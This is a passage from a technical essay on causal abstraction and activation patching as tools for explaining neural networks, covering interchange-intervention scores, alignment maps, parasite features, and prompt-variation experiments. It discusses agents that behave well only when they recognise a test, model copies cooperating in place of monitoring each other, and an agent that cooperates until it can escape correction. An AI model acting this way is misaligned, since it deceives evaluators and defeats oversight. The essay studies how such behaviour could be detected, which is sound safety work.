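Causal abstraction sets a standard for a complete explanation. The explanation is itself a structural causal model, with far fewer variables than the network. It explains the network if matching interventions on the two give matching results. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues:

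$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

L is the network, H is the simple model, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps that intervention to one on the simple model, and τ maps the network's resulting state to values of the simple model's variables. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this kind of agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter standard, therefore assigns each variable its own group of neurons.

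A small network, adapted from one by Geiger and colleagues, shows how to check this. It receives two pairs of numbers, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results. The network calculates:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

$$h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

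$$y = \max\big(0,\; |a - b| - 0.99(a + b)\big), \quad a = h_1 + h_2, \quad b = h_3 + h_4$$

It answers "yes" when y is 0. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together record whether the left pair matches.

Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 0, 0). Both pairs match, so y is 0 and the answer is "yes". The source input is (0, 1, 0, 0), where the left pair doesn't match and h₂ is 1. If we copy h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run, a becomes 1, y becomes 0.01 and the answer changes to "no". The answer in the simple model is also "no" when we set "left pair matches" to false and leave the right pair unchanged.

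The interchange-intervention score is the share of N such swaps in which the network and the simple model agree:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{swaps}} [\,\text{network's answer} = \text{simple model's answer}\,]$$

Copying both h₁ and h₂ scores 100% over all possible pairs of inputs. Suppose we wrongly guess that h₁ alone records whether the left pair matches. The swap above then fails because h₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying it leaves the network's answer at "yes". Over all pairs of inputs, this guess scores 69%, while swapping activations that have no influence would score 50%. A mistaken explanation can therefore score well above chance.

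Trained networks, however, usually spread a variable across many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to translate the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and translate back. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the swaps produce the answers predicted by the simple model. Geiger and others had earlier applied this method to a network trained on a version of the matching task. No groups of neurons fitted the simple model, but rotating the activations gave coordinates that did.

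### Flexible maps fit almost anything

A trained map may carry out the algorithm's computation itself, even if the network does not. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer can be set to produce any given answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order. Roughly, such a map can identify the input from the activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and output activations that make the network give that answer.

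They also tested maps on networks that couldn't solve the task. On the task with names, a map scored 100% even when the language models were untrained and had random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

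This is strong evidence against a claim overseers would like to make, that a high score shows which mechanism a system uses. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and training may not find it. For one algorithm in the matching task, which copies the first input, every kind of map tested stayed near 50%. The maps for the task with names also scored badly when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data.

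The best reply builds on that last result. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements the algorithm even when the map is contrived, because the map gives an experimenter perfect control over the network. But they argue that such a fact doesn't always explain much. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map won't do that. For example, a child who solves the matching task by comparing each pair should be able to do the same with arrows once she can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and others, who found that variables located with linear maps help predict how a model will answer altered versions of a task.

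Testing a map on inputs not used to train it is an easy and sensible safeguard. It protects less against long-term risk, because evaluators can only hold out inputs they already have.

### Parasite features

Another response is to allow only linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't enough either. In its first case, a map seems to show that a language model follows the absurd rule of using a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman".

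Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that an activation g is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, but nothing later in the network uses it. Another activation, n, makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. Both phrases are singular, so n is −1 for each. A linear map can mix the two activations into new coordinates, u = n + g and v = n − g:

| | g | n | u | v | Verb |
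|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 | is |
| The woman | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | is |
| The man, with the woman's u | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | are |
| The woman, with the man's u | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 | is |

Both swaps produce the verb the absurd rule predicts, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. The map has joined a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper calls the result a parasite feature and finds a similar one in Pythia-1b, a real language model.

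Running the model normally refutes this rule, so nobody would believe it. The paper's other case is more troubling because the explanation is plausible. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Researchers had suggested that it records whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64, which needs a carry, the model answers 91. If the suggestion is right, replacing that record with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this change reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

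The researchers then removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. If the model had depended on those dimensions to carry, removing them should have caused many more mistakes. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this test isn't conclusive. But the researchers could also use the same distinction between carrying and not carrying to shift answers by amounts other than ten, and such shifts have nothing to do with carrying.

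Parasite features would matter for a safety test that patching makes possible. Evaluators learn little from testing an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If they could find where the agent's network represents being in a test, they could copy the corresponding activations from ordinary work into a simulated dangerous task. This would change how the network represents its situation while keeping the task harmless. If the agent then misbehaved more often, it had probably been behaving well because it recognised the test.

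However, a parasite feature could produce the same result. Tests and ordinary work differ in many ways, so some direction probably separates them. If another direction makes harmful actions more likely, a trained map could combine the two, and a model would seem to have been hiding its intentions when it was not. Evaluators could reduce this risk by locating the record without examples of the misbehaviour they are looking for, and by checking that removing the record also changes what the agent does.

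### Several explanations for one network

Even a correct score of 100% may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it almost exhaustively. Several sets of logical steps solve this task. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check whether only the first is on or only the second is on.

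Méloux and colleagues tried two approaches that interpretability researchers use. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task alone, and then interpret it. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tried two algorithms and found ways to place both in the network with perfect scores, 159 in all.

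The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. These networks are much smaller than language models, and the problem may be different at that scale. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

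They also consider a pragmatic answer, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Defenders of alignment search had used this argument in an earlier dispute about misleading interventions. It is reasonable if engineers only want to change a known behaviour on familiar inputs, because any intervention that works will do. It is weaker for assurance, because two explanations that make the same predictions on every test may make different predictions about new inputs or the effects of further training. An overseer would then need to know which one is right.

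### Does the test assume a world model?

Interpretability researchers also use interventions to look for world models. For example, they train a probe to read the position of a board game from a network's activations. They then edit the activations so that the probe reads a different position, and check whether the network chooses moves that suit the new position.

Richens and colleagues warn that this argument risks being circular. The edits count as evidence of a world model if the agent adapts its behaviour sensibly after each one. But according to Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of interventions must already have a causal world model. Researchers who assume that the agent adapts this way are therefore assuming much of what they set out to prove. The probe is also at least partly trained on labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the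 model of the board is in the network, the probe, or both.

The warning applies to some of these experiments more than others. If researchers choose an edit beforehand and the network could have responded with nonsense, a sensible response is evidence about how the network uses the activations they edited. Counting sensible moves as confirmation is closer to circular if the researchers trained the edits to produce them. Alignment search trains its map that way, which is another reason to test the map on inputs that weren't used in training.

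Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by working from the agent's behaviour alone, though a probe might find knowledge that their method misses. Geiger and colleagues also see a similarity between the theorem about robust agents and the one about unrestricted maps. Both show that any system that behaves in a certain way must contain a certain structure, but neither limits how complicated the translation between the system and that structure can be.

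### Changing one thing in the prompt

Evaluators can also experiment without looking inside a model. They change one feature of the prompt or setting, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the model misbehaves:

$$\text{effect} = \text{misbehaviour rate with the feature} - \text{misbehaviour rate without it}$$

If researchers assign a feature at random, no confounder can explain a consistent difference between runs with and without it. They can also run each task both with and without the feature, so that differences between tasks cancel out. This works because a model with fixed weights can start every run afresh. Medical trials can rarely make the same comparison, because the first treatment may change the patient before the second.

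The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Kundu and colleagues has this design. The feature was the stated similarity between a model and its opponent, and cooperation counts as misbehaviour if one copy is meant to check another. For the six models that cooperated in none of ten answers at 0% and in all ten at 100%, the effect was 100 percentage points. If similarity made no difference, the chance that all ten cooperative answers out of twenty would fall in the second group is:

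$$\frac{1}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{1}{184{,}756}$$

The number in the prompt almost certainly changed what these models did, but it is less clear what about the number mattered. The random and unavailable scores in the same experiment served as a placebo. For the models that responded to them, the effect can't come entirely from reasoning about how similar the opponent really is.

Ten answers were enough because the effect was very large. If a feature instead raised misbehaviour from 5% to 10%, ten runs of each version would leave a margin of error of about 23 points on the difference, far larger than the five-point effect. Reducing the margin to five points would take roughly 210 runs of each. Measuring effects on rare catastrophic actions would take many more, which is one reason to combine these experiments with studies of a model's internals.

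A prompt experiment also shows only the effect of the words, which may change more than the evaluator intended, as the added sentence did in the C-4 conversation. Telling an agent that its work is real may not convince it. Patching could in principle change the belief directly, but evaluators would first have to find how the network represents it.

### Causal modelling or ordinary experiment?

Prompt experiments give little support to the causal-modelling programme. They rely on controlled comparison and random assignment, which evaluators could borrow from medicine without drawing a causal graph. A graph can help them notice that one sentence in a prompt changes two variables, but a careful experimenter might notice that anyway. Basic activation patching also uses ordinary experimental methods, though neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on.

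Causal abstraction is different because its definition uses structural causal models. Without them, it would be hard to say exactly what it means for a small algorithm to explain a network with billions of weights, or which interventions on the two should match. Critics have used the same definitions to prove that a perfect score can be meaningless, so structural causal models have at least helped describe the problem precisely, including the weaknesses of causal abstraction itself.

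Causal abstraction could also supply evidence that incentive analysis lacks, because it lets researchers test hypotheses about the trained network itself, not only about what training rewards. But the demonstrations described here use tasks such as matching shapes, completing sentences and adding numbers, for which researchers know the right answers and can propose sensible intermediate steps. Researchers could easily write a causal model of an agent that cooperates only until it can escape correction, but to test that hypothesis they would have to find the corresponding variable in a network that nobody designed to have one.
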